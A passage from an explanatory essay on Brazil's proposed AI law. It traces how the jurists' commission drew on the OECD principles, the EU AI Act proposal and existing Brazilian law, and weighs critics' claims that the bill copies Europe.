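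Credit scoring is missing from the high-risk list that Data Privacy Brasil sets out, and the consumer group Idec (2024) had already called its absence from an earlier version a gap in the law. With this change, the bank in the example would not have to carry out the impact assessment or meet the other high-risk duties unless the authority added credit scoring to the list or treated credit as an essential service. A rejected applicant would then lose the bill's rights to an explanation and to human review, and would have to rely on the general data protection law, which already lets people request a review of fully automated credit decisions.

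## The EU AI Act and the OECD principles as models

At the commission's first meeting, on 30 March 2022, Cueva named the five principles on which he saw a "relative consensus":

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- human-centred values and fairness
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability.

These are the OECD AI principles, in the OECD's own order. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted them in May 2019 as a non-binding recommendation, and Brazil, a non-member, endorsed them that year. In the sentence before the list, Cueva said that people were studying the ethics of AI at the OECD and in the European Union, but according to the Senado Federal's transcript, he did not say that the list came from the OECD.

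His second list, the ethical core on which he said studies agreed, seems to have come from a different source. Cueva named no study, but the list's eight items match, in the same order, the themes that Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center found in 2020 when they compared 36 sets of AI principles.

He then said that people in Europe were discussing regulation based on risk management, in which lawmakers would define in advance the activities risky enough to justify "more intense regulation". His examples were subliminal techniques that bypass a person's consciousness, the exploitation of a group's vulnerabilities such as age or disability, and biometric identification in some circumstances. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 would have banned all three, with exceptions for police use of biometric identification. "More intense regulation" is milder than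 a ban, and Cueva left out the fourth banned practice, social scoring by public authorities. He was summarising a long foreign text in two sentences, and he told the members only that it was relevant.

At the international seminar on 9 June, he said the European proposal had inspired the Chamber's text, Bill 21/2020, including its attention to risk and context. He said the bill did not adopt the proposal's bans and took its decentralised supervision from the United States. On liability, he contrasted the Chamber's rule with the caution and "respect for the precautionary principle" shown in Europe, according to Senado Federal.

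A reader could easily mistake this for a description of the commission's own draft, which did not exist yet. Liability was the only issue on which Cueva clearly sided with Europe. He reported the deputies' reasons for leaving out the bans, and he criticised vague norms without mentioning Europe.

Villas Bôas Cueva led the scientific coordination of a seminar on the proposed law on 17 April 2023 with Mendes, Bioni and Frazão, according to Data Privacy Brazil's notice, *Seminar*. The programme published by Migalhas lists him and Mendes as moderators of the opening lecture, which was followed by a panel on foreign models with Karine Perset, who led the OECD's AI unit. Neither the notice nor the programme quotes him.

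### From five principles to twelve

The commission turned the five OECD principles into twelve in Article 3 of its draft. Cueva quoted all twelve in the written version of his speech for the draft's delivery on 6 December 2022 (Senado Federal, *Discurso Comissão de Juristas*, 2022). The first repeats the first OECD principle almost word for word. The other four OECD principles also appear, but are longer or divided. Fairness, for example, became one principle on non-discrimination and another on justice, equity and inclusion.

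Most of the additions are what one would expect from a group of lawyers, such as due process, the chance to contest a decision, full reparation of harm, and records that let someone trace a decision to an accountable person or company. The list also includes precaution against systemic risks and effective human supervision.

Cueva did not read this list aloud at the delivery. He also left out the last line of the written speech, which describes the draft as a balance meant to "regulate without suffocating". That line is his most direct statement of what he hoped the draft would achieve, but he gave no argument for it in the speech.

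Palhares and Villela noted that the commission's final report drew on OECD recommendations, as Bill 21/2020 had, so the OECD's influence does little to distinguish the draft from that earlier bill. The European influence is easier to see in the rules that put the principles into practice.

### The draft and the European proposal

The main European text available to the Brazilian commission was the April 2021 proposal for the AI Act. EU governments agreed on their amended version on 6 December 2022, the day the Brazilian commission delivered its draft, and the European Parliament settled its position only in June 2023.

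| | Commission's draft, December 2022 | European proposal, April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | Harmful subliminal techniques, exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring by public bodies. Police may use live facial recognition only under a separate law and with a judge's permission | The same three, plus live biometric identification by police, with exceptions that require national law and prior authorisation |
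| Individual rights | Information, explanation and fair treatment at every level of risk. Contesting a result and human review if the effects are significant | No right to an explanation or to human review. Companies must disclose some uses, such as chatbots and deepfakes |
| Civil liability | Strict for high-risk and forbidden systems, presumed fault for the rest | No rules |
| Supervision | One central authority, chosen by the executive, alongside sector regulators | Authorities in each member state, with a European board to coordinate them |

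The Brazilian draft's borrowing from the European proposal is clearest in the bans and risk tiers. The two high-risk lists share many entries, from hiring to border control, and both texts let a public body add more without a new law. The exceptions for the police are also similar, though the Brazilian draft requires a crime with a maximum sentence above two years and the European proposal required at least three.

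The two texts differ most on individual rights. On 26 October 2023 Marcela Mattiuzzo, speaking for Ibrac, an institute for competition and trade law, told senators that she thought no other country had created specific rights for people affected by AI. She also criticised the bill for giving people the same rights whatever a system's risk, which she thought fitted badly with risk-based regulation. The right to an explanation did apply whatever the risk, but this was less true of contestation and human review. Senado Federal's *Ata da 11ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2023) records her remarks.

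Cueva's account of European liability rules was only partly accurate. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive that would have kept liability based on fault and made it easier for victims to prove their case. The Commission announced the directive's withdrawal in February 2025. The European text closest to the Brazilian rule is a resolution of October 2020, in which the European Parliament asked for strict liability for high-risk AI and presumed fault for other systems.

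Supervision differs partly because Brazil is one country and the EU has 27 member states. The Senate later moved from a single authority to a system of sector regulators coordinated by the national data protection authority.

### What the final EU Act added

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, about 20 months after the commission finished its work. Its largest addition concerns general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which people can use for many tasks. Their developers must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The commission's draft sorts systems by purpose, which works poorly for models without a single purpose. It contains only a brief provision on these models, and the Senate added more.

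The final Act bans further practices, including emotion recognition at work and in schools and the indiscriminate collection of internet images to build facial recognition databases. It also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a listed high-risk system significantly affects them. That right makes Mattiuzzo's remark about other countries out of date. When the Senate limited explanations to high-risk systems in December 2024, it therefore brought the bill closer to European law than the jurists' draft had been.

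The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk duties, and August 2027 for AI built into products that already had their own safety rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for the first group and August 2028 for the second, because the technical standards that companies needed were running late. Brazilian critics could fairly take this as a warning, since Europe's own regulators thought the timetable too tight despite having a large administration and a head start.

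### Whether Brazil copied Europe

In his 2023 article for RedeGN, Ramos wrote that the bill adopted a model extremely similar to the European one with little thought about its effects in Brazil. He feared that heavy obligations would strengthen the largest companies, which can best afford them. He also feared that a powerful central authority would be easier for industry to capture and would sideline prosecutors and courts.

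Critics were still making this complaint in May 2026, when an article in Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) said that the bill mirrored Europe's risk categories. The article also objected to making developers and operators strictly and jointly liable. Business associations feared that this would treat a small shop that uses an AI tool like the company that trained it.

These two objections are in tension. The European Act has no civil liability rules, so strict liability would be one of Brazil's departures from it. Brazil's Consumer Defence Code has imposed strict liability since 1990 and often makes the companies in a supply chain jointly liable. The Civil Code of 2002 also imposes liability without fault for activities that are risky by nature. The jurists may well have taken the idea for the two-level scheme from the European Parliament's resolution, but little in the scheme would be unfamiliar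 to a Brazilian judge.

The rights also draw on Brazilian law. At the seminar on 10 June 2022, Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, compared the European and Brazilian data protection laws. She said Europe's law generally forbids fully automated decisions with serious effects and guarantees human intervention in most of the cases it allows. Brazil's law lets people request a review, according to Senado Federal's *Ata da 8ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022). Congress originally guaranteed that a human would carry out this review, but later changes had removed the guarantee by 2019. The commission's draft would have restored it for AI decisions with significant effects. This history answers the charge that the draft copied the AI Act, but is a weaker answer to the broader charge that it followed Europe, since Brazil's data protection law was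 itself modelled largely on the European one.

The Brazilian bill and the EU AI Act also differ in how many obligations they impose and on whom. *Árvore Regulatória na União Europeia* (2024), by the Rio de Janeiro technology research institute ITS Rio, lists 57 obligations in a 2024 version of the bill and 39 in the EU AI Act. Of the 39 European obligations, 38 apply to developers and only 12 to distributors, while 35 of the 57 Brazilian ones apply to suppliers, distributors and deployers alike. The totals are a poor measure of burden, because some obligations cost far more to meet than others. But the differences show that the bill is not just a translation of the European text.

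Critics also point to Brazil's different economic position. Mattiuzzo told senators that the EU had had a coordinated AI plan since 2018 and Canada a strategy since 2017, while Brazil's own strategy still lacked much concrete content. She thought a law with detailed rights and duties should follow from the country's industrial aims. The federal government partly addressed this gap in July 2024 with an investment plan of about 23 billion reais, but by then the bill had been before the Senate for more than a year. ITS Rio's *Como regular a Inteligência Artificial?* (2024) looks beyond the EU and describes three regulatory models: applying existing laws, writing new rules for AI, and relying on ethical principles.

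A different objection is that principles written in rich countries neglect the inequalities of post-colonial societies. Fundação Heinrich Böll, a German political foundation that works in Brazil, published a technical note in 2024 to help readers judge how far the Brazilian debate had avoided an "uncritical legal transplant" and even colonisation. The objection is a little unfair to the OECD, whose first principle includes reducing economic, social and gender inequalities. But the OECD principles do not mention race, which is a serious omission in Brazil.

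Mendes had said at the seminar on 9 June 2022 that inequality, discrimination and structural racism could worsen the risks of AI in Brazil. The draft's definitions of discrimination follow the Inter-American Convention against Racism, which Brazil had brought into force that year, and cover indirect discrimination as well as distinctions based on race, social class or geographic origin.

Of the 26 speakers whom Cueva's written speech lists for the commission's international seminar, most worked for European or American institutions, including two from the European Commission. Of the organisations represented, only Derechos Digitales and the Africa Digital Rights' Hub were based in Latin America or Africa. Yet Bioni said at the delivery that the commission had gathered views from the global north and south on an equal footing, according to Senado Federal. The Brazilian hearings did more to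 bring in local experience.

Supporters of regulation now tend to present the bill as Brazil's own choice among foreign influences. The title of Bioni and colleagues' 2025 article rejects copying either Europe or Texas, and Albino (2026), in *Regular a IA é disputar quem organiza o nosso futuro*, argued that Brazil could learn from foreign models while starting from its own circumstances. No reply from Cueva could be traced. His 2022 remarks show that he thought Brazil could learn from Europe, but he did not say how much of the European model it should adopt.

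Judging by the texts, the commission took its tiers and most of its bans from Europe and based much of the rest on Brazilian law, so "copy" is too strong a word. Whether the rules suit Brazil is a separate question. Ramos's concern that heavy duties favour large companies does not depend on where the duties came from.
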